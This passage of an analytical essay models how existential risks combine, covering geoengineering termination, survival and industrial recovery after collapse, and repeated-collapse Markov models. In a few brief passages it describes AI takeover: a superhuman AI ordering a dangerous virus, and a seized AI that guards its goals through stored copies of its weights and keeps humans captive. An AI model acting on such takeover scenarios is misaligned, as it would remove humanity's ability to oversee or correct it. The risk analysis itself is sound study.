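Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate the idea with the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack had closed one airport, and the diverted planes crowded another. Because of the congestion, planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off, and two of them collided on the runway. The attack had indirectly removed the precaution that would have kept them apart.

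Brennan (2019), in *Combination existential risks*, starts from animals. Extinction often has several causes: rhinos suffer from both poaching and habitat loss, and the black-footed ferret lost both its habitat and much of its prey. Brennan describes three ways in which something similar could happen to humans:

- Several disasters wear down the population. A nuclear war kills everyone outside New Zealand, then a pandemic and natural disasters strike the survivors, until there are too few people left for the population to sustain itself.
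- One event sets off another. Climate change creates international tension, which leads to a world war or to a race in which someone deploys a misaligned AI.
- Two failures are both necessary. A moderately superhuman AI orders a dangerous virus from a laboratory, and the laboratory makes it without recognising what it is.

These are stories rather than estimates, and Brennan gives no probabilities. They also affect the total risk in different ways.

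If one existential catastrophe triggers another, the total risk does not change. In the earlier example, where a nuclear war makes a pandemic more likely, the total is 18% if both are existential catastrophes. It would still be 18% if a war made a pandemic certain, because the war would already count as an existential catastrophe. A trigger increases total risk only when it is not itself an existential catastrophe, as with climate change in Brennan's story.

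For disasters that wear humanity down, we can work out when correlation does harm. Take two global catastrophes, each with a probability of 10%. Let s be the chance that one of them becomes existential if it comes alone, and t the chance that the pair becomes existential if both come. The total risk is

s × P(exactly one) + t × P(both)

The probability of exactly one is 0.2 − 2 × P(both), so the total risk equals

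0.2 × s + (t − 2s) × P(both)

Positive correlation increases P(both), so it raises the total risk if the pair is more than twice as dangerous as one catastrophe alone (t > 2s) and lowers it if t is less than 2s. The table uses an s of 5% and compares independent catastrophes with the good and the bad world.

| Chance that the pair becomes existential (t) | Total risk if independent | Total risk if correlated |
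|---|---|---|
| 5% (the second adds no danger) | 0.95% | 0.90% |
| 10% (twice as dangerous as one) | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 30% | 1.20% | 1.40% |
| 80% | 1.70% | 2.40% |

The rule also covers the 19% and 18% in the original example, where each catastrophe was existential by itself, so s and t were both 1 and the second could do no further harm. When s is small, correlation can raise the total risk much more than it can lower it. It lowers the total most when the second catastrophe adds no danger, and then by only 0.05 percentage points. If the pair were certain to be existential, correlation would raise the total by 0.9 percentage points.

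### A collapse that interrupts geoengineering

The most detailed case is in *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013), which considers a world that limits global warming by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight. This method leaves the greenhouse gases in the air, so if people used it to mask a high level of warming and then suddenly stopped, temperatures would rebound towards the level they would otherwise have reached (Parker and Irvine, 2018).

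People who were spraying aerosols to cool the planet would have strong reasons to continue. But a pandemic, nuclear war or other catastrophe could cause a collapse that left nobody able to do so, and the planet would then warm rapidly when the survivors were least able to cope. Because the collapse would cause the warming, the two risks are not independent.

According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), society should use geoengineering only if climate change alone is more likely to cause a global catastrophe than the double catastrophe is, in which another catastrophe stops the spraying and warming follows. This rule assumes that the aim is to minimise global catastrophic risk and that spraying is the best form of geoengineering. In Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, Baum argued that a decision about geoengineering has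 to consider how likely other catastrophes are, whether they would stop the spraying, and whether people could endure the warming that followed.

The same comparison works for existential risk. Suppose spraying would remove all of Ord's 1 in 1,000 climate risk, and there is a 10% chance of a collapse that stops it. Spraying then raises the total risk if the rebound increases the chance that such a collapse becomes existential by more than one percentage point. The 10% is only an illustration, but the threshold is low. However, the collapse would have to prevent anyone from flying planes or balloons for months while still leaving survivors for the warming to harm. Survivors would also face a hotter world without geoengineering, though they would have had longer to adapt.

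### How far combinations reverse the result

Combinations probably change little for AI, the largest risk in Ord's table. If AI systems take permanent control, the catastrophe is existential whatever else happens, so correlation with other risks still lowers the total. Nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics could do enormous damage, but on Ord's figures each is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe this century. For these, the risk from a combination could easily exceed the sum of the individual risks.

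In *The precipice*, Ord says that many global catastrophes also act as existential risk factors, since humanity may be more vulnerable afterwards. He thinks that war between great powers contributes more than a percentage point of existential risk, mostly through other catastrophes. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, finds it unclear how plausible nuclear war, pandemics and environmental degradation are as causes of extinction. The review argues that a civilisation that avoids them will nevertheless be far better placed to respond to any extinction-level threat.

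If Ord's entries already include such routes, the total still lies between 10% and 19%. If someone estimates each risk as though the others did not exist, the true total may be higher than the sum of the estimates, because a catastrophe that requires two events is not counted under either. This mistake is easy to make, since most research on global catastrophes had examined one risk at a time, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

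Nobody has good estimates of s or t for real pairs of catastrophes. For nuclear war and pandemics, both values depend heavily on whether the survivors of a collapse would recover, and on whether they would still recover if another disaster struck before they had recovered from the first.

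## What recovery after collapse means and how likely it is

The chance of recovery depends on what has to recover. After a collapse, people use the word for at least four different outcomes:

- survival, where enough people live and have children for humanity to continue
- the return of agriculture and states
- the return of industry, with powered machines, large-scale production of metals and chemicals, and modern science
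- a lasting, good future, in which the new civilisation avoids destroying itself and does something worthwhile with what it has rebuilt

As before, "recovery" on its own means regaining advanced civilisation, which corresponds to the return of industry.

Each outcome normally depends on the ones before it, so the probability falls at every step. Suppose humanity has a 99% chance of surviving a collapse, the survivors have a 95% chance of building agricultural states, those states have an 80% chance of industrialising, and the new industrial civilisation has a 50% chance of a lasting, good future. The overall chance of such a future is then about 38%. If our own civilisation would have a 50% chance without a collapse, the collapse reduces humanity's chance by about a quarter. These figures are invented, but they show how two people who say that recovery is "very likely" can mean quite different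 things.

*Fruit picking as an existential risk* notes that recovery has no standard definition and proposes defining it as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilisation can cause its own collapse. Recovery in this sense returns a civilisation to the point where its own technology starts to endanger it.

### What history covers

Most of the historical evidence is about farming societies. *How long until recovery after collapse?* divides the path from foraging bands to a global civilisation into stages, and points out that recovery time depends on where a society started, how far it fell and how much it has to regain. Past population declines mostly took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest downturn in one sample lasted 2,000 years. Societies that had declined more frequently tended to recover faster, which is slightly worrying because modern civilisation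 has almost no experience of decline and recovery.

*existential risk and future of humanity* (2020) draws a more hopeful lesson from the great bubonic plagues, which killed between 25% and 50% of people in the affected regions. Civilisation there faltered but recovered. But those societies still had farms, animals, tools and neighbours to trade with, so the plagues are good evidence that a society can lose half its people without collapsing, and much weaker evidence about what happens after a worldwide collapse.

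### Rodriguez's three catastrophes

80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* says that very few people have studied the question seriously and suggests that Rodriguez may have spent the most time on it. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez (2020) considers only survival, meaning whether a collapse would cause human extinction within about a generation. She leaves out the chance of the catastrophe itself, a second catastrophe, and extinction after centuries of stagnation.

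Rodriguez defines the collapse of civilisation as nearly all the world's critical systems producing little or nothing for more than six months. These systems include industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. Her definition is broader than the loss of industrial civilisation because such a breakdown could be temporary.

She considers three cases.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
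|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate deaths | 50% | 90% | 99.99% |
| People left at first | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Other damage | None | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling |
| Example | A pandemic | Nuclear war and nuclear winter | War with nuclear and biological weapons |
| People left later | Tens of millions | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Probably tens of thousands |
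| Extinction within a generation | Exceedingly unlikely | Very unlikely | Fairly unlikely |

In case 1, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, the food and other goods in shops and warehouses would support billions of people for only several months to a year. She expects survivors to fight over these supplies until so few people remain that what is left would probably last them between one and ten years. She calls this time the grace period, following Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation. People who have never farmed or hunted could learn during it.

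There is good reason to doubt that survivors would learn to feed themselves in time. The Franklin expedition's more than 100 men were fit and well supplied, but they slowly died in parts of the Arctic where the Inuit lived comfortably, because they did not know how the Inuit hunted. Rodriguez replies that between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. Even if only a small fraction could keep farming, tens of millions of people would know how to feed themselves. Others could use libraries. She checked a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that lost expeditions had lacked, and found almost all of it or a close substitute.

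After the supplies run out, the land limits the population. Rodriguez cites estimates that the Earth could feed about 10 million hunter-gatherers with very primitive tools, or as many as three billion farmers with advanced traditional methods and a mostly vegetarian diet. Even the lower figure is far above the minimum viable population, the number of people needed to preserve enough genetic diversity to repopulate the planet. She puts this minimum at 100 to 1,000 people, and adds that a smaller group would not necessarily die out. About ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from a population of some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

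Case 2 adds a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight. In the models Rodriguez cites, a war between the United States and Russia lowers temperatures by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but only 5 to 10°C in the Southern. Farming might therefore remain possible in Australia, New Zealand and parts of South America and Central Africa. Rodriguez assumes that the war destroys 55% of the stored supplies and the cold lasts between one and ten years. She also estimates that fallout from today's arsenals could make up to 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land lethal. That could kill an enormous number of people, but most land would stay below the lethal level.

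In case 3 there are so few people that even the scarcest supplies would in theory last 50 years, so decay matters more than demand. The new problem is isolation. If 800,000 people were spread across the world in bands of ten, each band would be too small to sustain itself. But a band would only have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another, and survivors could light fires on high ground or repair radios. Rodriguez thinks that at least some groups would join up within a generation. (One sentence in her discussion calls extinction "fairly likely" in this case, which contradicts both her summary and her conclusion.)

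She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of initial survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. To reach that point, a catastrophe would have to kill more than 99.999% of people directly.

*Extinction of the human species*, the 2025 review by Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh, also finds that humanity would be hard to wipe out, as *What could go wrong?* reports. Most catastrophes leave some region habitable, perhaps Australia after a supervolcano. ÓhÉigeartaigh worries more about power and food systems failing one after another, which would cause chaos and leave people less able to withstand the next disaster. Rodriguez deliberately leaves that next disaster out of the analysis.

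### When survivors share the same fate

Rodriguez's main argument for survival is that scattered groups would face different dangers. A drought might kill everyone in one valley while people elsewhere had a normal harvest. If n groups each have an independent probability q of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is qⁿ. The table applies this formula to the 800,000 people in case 3.

| Size and number of groups | Extinction if each group has a 99% chance of dying out | If 90% |
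|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 0.03% | Almost zero |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 45% | 0.02% |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 92% | 43% |

Rodriguez thinks 90% is the highest reasonable figure for a group of 10,000, and 80% for a group of 100,000. The 80% figure gives a 17% chance of extinction. So even at her upper limits, the chance of extinction depends greatly on how people are distributed.

The chance of extinction depends even more on whether the groups' fates are independent. Suppose there are 80 groups of 10,000, and we do not know how hostile the world will be after the catastrophe. There is a 50% chance that the world is hostile and every group has a 99% chance of dying out, and a 50% chance that it is milder and every group has an 81% chance. Each group's average chance of dying out is still 90%. But the chance that all 80 die out is 45% in the hostile world and almost zero in the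 milder one, so the overall chance of extinction is about 22%, roughly a thousand times the 0.02% in the table. The mathematics is the same as for two reactor valves with one unknown failure rate, but with 80 groups instead of two valves.

Rodriguez names several things that could affect all the groups together, including nuclear winter and the shock and distrust that people might feel after seeing most of humanity die. She warns that the more closely the groups' fates are correlated, the more her calculations underestimate the risk. She still thinks independence is a fairly robust assumption in case 3, because the survivors would be so scattered. That is reasonable for local floods and outbreaks, but a mistake about how hard it is to learn farming from a book would apply to every group, however far apart they were.

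She is also unsure how often natural disasters would strike and whether groups would avoid each other for fear of disease. Extinction is also easier to imagine if only one small region stays habitable, because a single disaster or attack could then reach everyone. She describes the work as a first step, says she spent between one and ten hours on most of the topics, and calls the sources for her food-stock estimates particularly poor. Her case that a few people would survive somewhere is still strong, but it provides very little evidence about whether their descendants would build another industrial civilisation.

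### How long until industry returns

Rodriguez took up that question in a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and posted on the EA Forum in October 2022. She warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong, and said she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely. She starts from a pessimistic scenario, a world of hunter-gatherers who have to repeat both the agricultural and the industrial revolutions.

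Agriculture looks like the easier of the two to recover. People in several separate regions developed it within about 5,000 years of each other, after the climate became warmer and more stable at the end of the last glacial period. Rodriguez expects it to return within years if the climate is suitable.

Industrialisation began independently only once, in 18th-century Britain, and we can't tell from one case whether it was likely or a fluke. Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song China came close. Song China had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machines before its growth stalled in the 13th century. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture of invention. We would also expect a single industrial revolution in a connected world, because other countries could copy Britain once it had industrialised.

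Rodriguez tries to allow for both views. She assumes that industry has the same chance of appearing each year, however long people have waited. If Britain industrialised about when we should have expected, the average wait after agriculture begins is about 10,000 years. If Britain was lucky, and industry would appear that early in only one in ten reruns of history, the average is about 90,000 years.

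She then shortens these times, because survivors would inherit books, tools and institutions. Her estimates of the effect on speed are:

| Factor | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

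The low figures multiply to 2.7 and the high ones to 90, which Rodriguez reports as an acceleration of 3 to 90 times. That reduces the 10,000 years to between 100 and 3,700, and the 90,000 years to between 1,000 and 33,000. But institutions account for most of the acceleration, and she calls her view of them very speculative. Without the figures for institutions, the combined effect would range from about half the original speed to nine times as fast.

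To turn these times into a probability, she treats recovery as a race against natural extinction. Her figures fit a simple formula. If the average time until recovery is T years and the average time until natural extinction is M years, and each is equally likely in any year, then the chance that recovery comes first is

M / (M + T)

If M is 14,000 and T is 10,000, for example, the chance is 14,000/24,000, or 58%. Rodriguez takes two values of M from a study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), who estimated the risk from natural causes using how long our species and genus have survived.

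| Time until industry returns | Chance if M is 870,000 years | Chance if M is 14,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years, as long as it took *Homo sapiens* | 74% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 years | 99% | 58% |
| 100 to 3,700 years | 99.6–99.99% | 81–99% |
| 1,000 to 33,000 years | 97–99.9% | 32–93% |

Her summary gives only the figures from 97% to 99.99%, which use the longer M. The 32% figure is very pessimistic, because the 2019 study found that the annual risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and likely below one in 87,000. At one in 87,000, the chance is still nearly three quarters even with a wait of 33,000 years.

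A bigger problem is that the formula assumes industry will eventually return if people survive long enough. If there is a 20% chance that something makes re-industrialisation impossible, such as a lack of usable fuel, the chance of recovery can't exceed 80%, however low the rate of natural extinction is. The 97% to 99.99% range is best read as the chance of recovery if no permanent obstacle exists.

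### Books, crops and scrap metal

Rodriguez relies heavily on Dartnell's book *The Knowledge* for the practical side of rebuilding. Survivors could use existing crops or take old varieties from seed banks instead of domesticating wild plants again. They could make fertiliser from manure, wood ash and crushed bones, and learn crop rotation from books. With methods like those of the British agricultural revolution, one farm worker could free five others to do something else.

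Survivors would also find an enormous amount of refined metal. Early metalworkers had to mine ore and build smelting furnaces, but survivors could begin by melting scrap. The first precise metal screw threads took two or three centuries to develop, so finding a single good screw and using it to cut more could save generations of work. During the Bosnian War, civilians made floating generators from car alternators and other basic parts.

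Knowledge is more likely to survive than most machines. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries worldwide. About 80,000 are in countries that have extremely dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and books can last for centuries in a dry climate. Survivors who knew only that germs cause disease, and that sugar, salt and clean water can save someone with severe diarrhoea, would be healthier than most people in 1800.

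However, some skills are hard to learn from a book. People in the Vanuatu archipelago lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and were stuck on one island for generations. Europeans largely forgot how to make concrete structures and didn't relearn until 1824, although the Pantheon, with its concrete dome, was still standing in Rome. In a small population, most pupils end up worse at a craft than their teacher, and there are too few pupils to expect an exceptional one who makes up the loss. Rodriguez replies that neither the islanders nor the Romans had millions of printed books. Such books help most with skills that someone has fully written down.

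A violent grace period could make the loss worse. A commenter on the draft suggested that the people who wanted to read and rebuild might be the first to die in the fighting. Low farm output can also be self-perpetuating. If a village harvests barely enough to eat, nobody wants to risk the crop on a new method, and the population stays too small to produce many inventions.

### Rebuilding without easy coal and oil

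A shortage of fuel is the main reason to doubt that industry would return. Dartnell (2015), in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, asked whether a new society could industrialise after we had used up the accessible coal, oil and gas. According to the Long Now Foundation's *how hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, he answered, "Maybe – but it would be extremely difficult."

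The hardest part of rebuilding without fossil fuels is producing enough heat. Smelting metal and making glass, concrete and artificial fertiliser all need a great deal of it, and fossil fuels supply most of it today. Water and wind can generate electricity, and mirrors can concentrate sunlight, but according to extracts in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, sunlight can't easily produce the temperatures inside a blast furnace. The main alternative is burning wood or charcoal. Dartnell thinks the best chance may be a mixture of wood fuel and renewable energy.

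The order of invention may matter too. Early steam engines wasted most of their fuel, and people could afford to run them because coal was cheap. The essay reposted as *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016) questions whether anyone without coal would have had the chance to test and gradually improve such engines, and whether a society could go straight to internal combustion engines without that experience. Survivors would have old engines and books to study, so they might skip some of these steps, but they would still need fuel for any engines they built.

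Oil would be harder to replace by hand because we have already used the crude that was easiest to extract (Dartnell, quoted in Lall (2015), *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*). Coal is more disputed. Rodriguez points out that the world's largest coal mine, North Antelope Rochelle in the United States, is a surface mine and produced about 100 million tons in 2018. That is double what Great Britain produced in 1850, a century into its industrial revolution. She concludes that there is enough accessible coal to industrialise again, with charcoal as a supplement.

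Rodriguez and Dartnell disagree less than it seems, because Dartnell asks what would happen if the easy fuel were gone, while Rodriguez argues that some of it is still there. If mining continues, survivors of a collapse in 2100 will have less surface coal than survivors of a collapse today. William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote *What We Owe The Future* (2022), thinks humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died, though it might take centuries. He too makes an exception for a world that has used up its fossil fuels, and he once recommended Dartnell's work as the only other detailed treatment of recovery he knew.

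These authors' agreement that recovery is likely is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views separately. Dartnell supervised both of Rodriguez's studies, and MacAskill gave her guidance. Her work on industry also draws on conversations with Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" in the volume described in the P2P Foundation's *How Worlds Collapse*.

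Climate is the main reason Rodriguez became more pessimistic. Extreme warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. In a passage quoted by Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), MacAskill finds it hard to see how climate change could lead directly to collapse, because temperate regions would suffer less and richer countries could adapt. Those are reasons to think our civilisation would survive the warming, but survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic would have to farm in the same hotter world without modern irrigation, crop breeding or trade.

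We also can't infer the chance of recovery from Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate of the risk from nuclear war, because it covers both extinction and failure to recover. Even if the chance of extinction were negligible, the estimate would fit either a 10% chance of collapse with a 1% chance of failing to recover from it, or a 1% chance of collapse with a 10% chance of failing to recover.

### A model of repeated collapse

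A civilisation that regains industry can collapse again. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, a forum post from October 2022, therefore estimates the chance of eventually settling other star systems, however many collapses happen on the way. It divides the future into seven states:

- Extinction.
- Survival, the years or decades in which people struggle to stay alive after an extreme catastrophe.
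- Preindustrial, with technology from before the first industrial revolution.
- Industrial, with technology like that of the first industrial revolution but no means of destroying civilisation.
- Perils, when people can build technology that could cause a collapse or something as bad as extinction, but do not yet have several self-sustaining colonies.
- Multiplanetary, with at least two settlements that could each carry on without the other.
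- Interstellar, with self-sustaining colonies in at least two star systems, which the post treats as safe from existential catastrophe.

The model is a Markov chain, meaning the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state. We are now in the Perils state. From there, civilisation can advance to Multiplanetary, go extinct, or fall back to an earlier state and try to advance again. In the simplest version, the probabilities are the same on every attempt.

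A reduced version shows how the calculation works. Suppose that a civilisation in Perils has a 50% chance of reaching the stars without a collapse, a 10% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of collapse, and that after a collapse it has a 90% chance of getting back to Perils. If S is the chance of eventual success, then

S = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 × S

so S is 0.5/0.64, or 78%. Just after a collapse, the chance of success is 90% of that, or 70%.

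*Fruit picking as an existential risk* measures such losses in "units of extinction", where one unit is the expected value humanity would lose by going extinct today. If all that matters is reaching the stars, the loss from this collapse is 0.1 units. When every attempt has the same odds, the loss in these units equals the chance of not recovering.

The post's second version, the decay model, lets the odds change after each collapse. Each civilisation tends to use the most accessible resources first, and later ones can recycle only part of what it leaves. The post suggests that coal might remain for the first rebuilding but not for later ones, and that phosphorus reserves, needed for fertiliser, might run out around the second or third. Rodriguez also doubts that resources would last through many collapses. But people who knew that a civilisation had destroyed itself might be more careful,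 which could improve their chances at first.

The table uses invented odds that get worse each time.

| Civilisation | Reaches the stars without collapsing | Goes extinct | Collapses | Rebuilds after collapse | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 10% | 40% | 90% | 62% |
| Second | 30% | 10% | 60% | 50% | 33% |
| Third | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 10% |

The chance of rebuilding after the first collapse is still 90%, but the second civilisation would have only a 33% chance of success. The overall chance of success just after the collapse is therefore 0.9 × 33%, or 30%, compared with 62% before it. The loss from collapse is now 0.52 times the loss from extinction, instead of 0.1 times. The post includes a guess, without supporting estimates, that some plausible assumptions will make the two losses comparable. The argument that collapse would be a small loss because industry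 would probably be regained assumes that later civilisations would have about as good a chance of success as ours.

A third version of the model divides Perils into years of progress so that it can also account for smaller setbacks. In the post's example, a depression sets progress back by ten years while the risk of collapse is 0.2% a year. The extra ten years lower the chance of getting through Perils without a collapse by about 2%. If a collapse reduces the chance of success by 20%, the depression lowers the expected value of the future by about 0.4%.

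All three versions count previous collapses but otherwise ignore how a civilisation reached its present state. A wait of 10,000 years might help, for instance, because excess carbon dioxide would have left the air and forests would have regrown. The versions also represent AI only crudely and do not consider whether a collapse would change people's values. Because they measure only whether civilisation lasts, and not whether its future is good, a cruel interstellar empire would count as a success. In research covered in Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?*, the survival of technological civilisations also depends partly on how they recover from collapse, govern themselves and use resources.

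### What depends on the cause of the collapse

Some of the unknowns would be the same whatever caused the collapse. Nobody knows whether Britain's industrial revolution was likely or a fluke, how much survivors could learn from books, or how small a population can become before it dies out. We also don't know whether a second civilisation would handle dangerous technology better than ours has. The amount of surface coal left depends mainly on when the collapse happens.

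Other unknowns differ from one catastrophe to another.

| | Pandemic | Nuclear war | Extreme warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and machines | Mostly intact | Heavily damaged in some countries | Damaged by more frequent disasters |
| Conditions for farming | Normal | Up to ten years of severe cooling | Possibly worse for hundreds of thousands of years |
| Dangers for survivors | A lingering pathogen, groups avoiding each other | Fallout, leftover weapons, further fighting | More hurricanes and droughts |

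Recovery also depends on how many people survive. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would leave far more people with technical skills than a war that killed 99.99%. The type of catastrophe may also affect which resources remain. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* suggests that a nuclear war would destroy goods that several later civilisations could have used, while a pandemic would leave them behind.

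Even an uncertainty that several risks share may therefore matter more after one catastrophe than after another. If industrialising requires cheap coal, recovery is less likely after both a pandemic and a nuclear war. But after a pandemic, people might still have working hydroelectric dams and enough engineers to keep them going. Rodriguez thinks some dams could run for several years unattended. Survivors of a nuclear war might instead have to start by burning firewood for energy.

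## How uncertainty about recovery links some risks and not others

The survivors of a pandemic and the survivors of a nuclear war might start from very different places, but both would have to rebuild industry. Suppose for now that they are equally likely to succeed, and call this chance of recovery r. For each cause i, let e_i be the chance that it leads directly to an existential catastrophe, and c_i the chance that it leads to a collapse instead. Since a collapse is existential only if recovery fails, the existential risk from cause i is

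p_i = e_i + c_i × (1 − r)

Now suppose we know e_i and c_i for every cause but are unsure about r. If r is higher than its mean by some amount, p_i is lower than its mean by c_i times that amount. For two causes i and j, the product of the deviations is c_i × c_j × (r − E(r))². The average of this product is the covariance:

Cov(p_i, p_j) = c_i × c_j × Var(r)

The covariance is positive unless we are certain about r or at least one of the causes can't produce a collapse, in which case it is zero. The direct risks e_i and e_j do not affect it, because learning about recovery does not change them.

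### An illustration with three causes

In this invented example, r is equally likely to be 95% or 40%.

| Cause | Direct catastrophe (e) | Collapse (c) | Existential risk if r is 95% | Existential risk if r is 40% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0% | 5% | 0.25% | 3% | 1.625% |
| Pandemic | 1% | 4% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| AI takeover | 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If recovery is hard, the risk from nuclear war is 12 times as high as if recovery is easy, and the risk from pandemics is nearly three times as high. The two risks are therefore perfectly correlated. The risk of AI takeover is the same either way.

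Yet the correlation hardly affects the total risk. Each value of r is 27.5 percentage points from the mean, so the variance is 0.275², or 0.0756. The covariance between the nuclear and pandemic risks is therefore 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.0756, or about 0.015 percentage points. Treating the two risks as independent gives a total of 3.89%, and allowing for the correlation gives 3.87%. With AI takeover included, the totals are 8.69% and 8.68%.

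The effect is small because the chance of two collapses is 0.2%. More extreme uncertainty about r would not increase the effect much. The variance of a probability can't exceed one quarter, so the covariance here can't exceed a quarter of 0.2%, or 0.05 percentage points. For it to reach one percentage point, each cause would need about a 20% chance of producing a collapse, and we would have to think that recovery was equally likely to be certain or impossible.

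The shared unknown affects the uncertainty in the total much more. The total risk is 6.4% if recovery is easy and 11.0% if it is hard. If recovery after a war and recovery after a pandemic were separate unknowns, there would be a 50% chance that one was easy and the other hard, and the total would then be 8.5% or 9.0%. So someone who wrongly treats them as separate gets nearly the right total but is too confident in that estimate.

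Small changes in r also matter a great deal when recovery is likely. In a footnote quoted in *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at 95% or more with today's natural resources, and below 90% if we have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. A fall from 95% to 90% doubles the nuclear risk in the example, from 0.25% to 0.5%.

In reality we are also unsure how likely each cause is to produce a collapse. If these uncertainties are independent of each other and of r, the covariance formula still holds with the means of c_i and c_j, but the risks are no longer perfectly correlated. Suppose the chance of a collapse is equally likely to be 1% or 9% for nuclear war, and 1% or 7% for a pandemic. The covariance is still 0.015 percentage points, but the correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfectly correlated quantities and 0 for uncorrelated ones,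 falls from 1 to about 0.4. This partly supports the reply in *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* that uncertainties about different risks will often be independent, since two risks can both depend on r while most of the uncertainty about each comes from other sources.

### Where the chance of recovery depends on the cause

If the chance of recovery is r_i after a collapse from cause i and r_j after one from cause j, the covariance becomes

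Cov(p_i, p_j) = c_i × c_j × Cov(r_i, r_j)

Suppose the only unknown is whether survivors can find enough fuel. If they can, the chance of recovery is 98% after a pandemic and 90% after a nuclear war. If they can't, it is 80% after a pandemic and 20% after a nuclear war, because a pandemic leaves dams and engineers. The nuclear risk is then 0.5% with enough fuel and 4% without it, while the pandemic risk is 1.08% or 1.8%. Both risks still depend on the same fact, but the covariance falls to 0.006 percentage points because the pandemic risk changes so little.

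If recovery from a nuclear war depended on the length of the nuclear winter, and recovery from a pandemic depended on whether the pathogen lingered, the covariance could be zero. The truth is probably somewhere between this case and one where both recoveries depend on the same factors, since the two groups of survivors would share some problems but not others.

AI takeover is an exception for another reason. People might survive it, but they would not be free to rebuild. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi for the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligent AI keeps our species alive much as we conserve giant pandas. Surface coal and old engineering manuals would not help these survivors rebuild, because the AI would decide what happened to them. So if AI doom means a takeover, Moss's pair, AI and pandemics,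 is a good example of independence as far as recovery is concerned.

This depends on the takeover being permanent. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) explains how AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. People could store copies of the AI's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in many places, and reload the original to check whether later versions had kept its goals. An AI that had seized power could presumably protect its own goals in the same way.

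An AI catastrophe could also be an ordinary collapse. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* raises the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do) would "merely collapse our society", for instance by triggering a nuclear launch or shutting down communications. If the AI did not survive or did not keep control, people could try to rebuild.

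Suppose that half of the 5% AI risk in the example is a risk of collapse, so that e and c are both 2.5%. The existential risk from AI is then 2.6% if recovery is easy and 4% if it is hard, and its covariance with the nuclear risk is 0.009 percentage points. The mean risk from AI also falls from 5% to 3.3%, because people would recover from some collapses. This fall affects the total risk far more than the new correlation does.

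### Facing the same dangers again

So far, a collapse followed by recovery has counted as no loss at all. But a civilisation that recovers may have worse prospects than ours. Let v be the expected value of its future divided by the expected value of ours if no catastrophe happens. The expected loss from cause i, measured in the "units of extinction" of *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, is then

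e_i + c_i × (1 − r × v)

*Fruit picking* offers a simple way to estimate v. It counts only civilisations that spread to other stars, and takes the chance that a civilisation does so without a collapse to be

(1 − annual risk of collapse)^(years needed)

In one of its cases, the journey takes 120 years from the first nuclear bombs in 1945, and 80 of those years have passed. Later civilisations need longer because we have used the most accessible resources, and the essay calls the multiplier "friction". The formula gives these chances of success:

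| Civilisation | Annual risk 0.1% | Annual risk 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Ours, with 40 years left | 96% | 89% |
| The next one, with no friction | 89% | 70% |
| The next one, with a friction of 1.4 | 84% | 60% |
| The next one, with a friction of 4 | 62% | 24% |
| The next one, with a friction of 16 | 15% | 0.3% |

Even without friction, the next civilisation is less likely than ours to survive the dangerous period, because it must get through all 120 years and we have only 40 left. With a friction of 4 and an annual risk of 0.1%, v is 62% divided by 96%, or about 0.64. The expected loss from nuclear war in the earlier example is then 1.9% if recovery is easy and 3.7% if it is hard, instead of 0.25% and 3%. A low v therefore matters most to people who are confident about recovery. It also makes uncertainty about r less important, because there is less to gain from recovering.

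Nobody has measured friction, and according to the essay, it is hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude. But friction applies to civilisations that rebuild after any kind of collapse, so it is another unknown that nuclear war and pandemics share.

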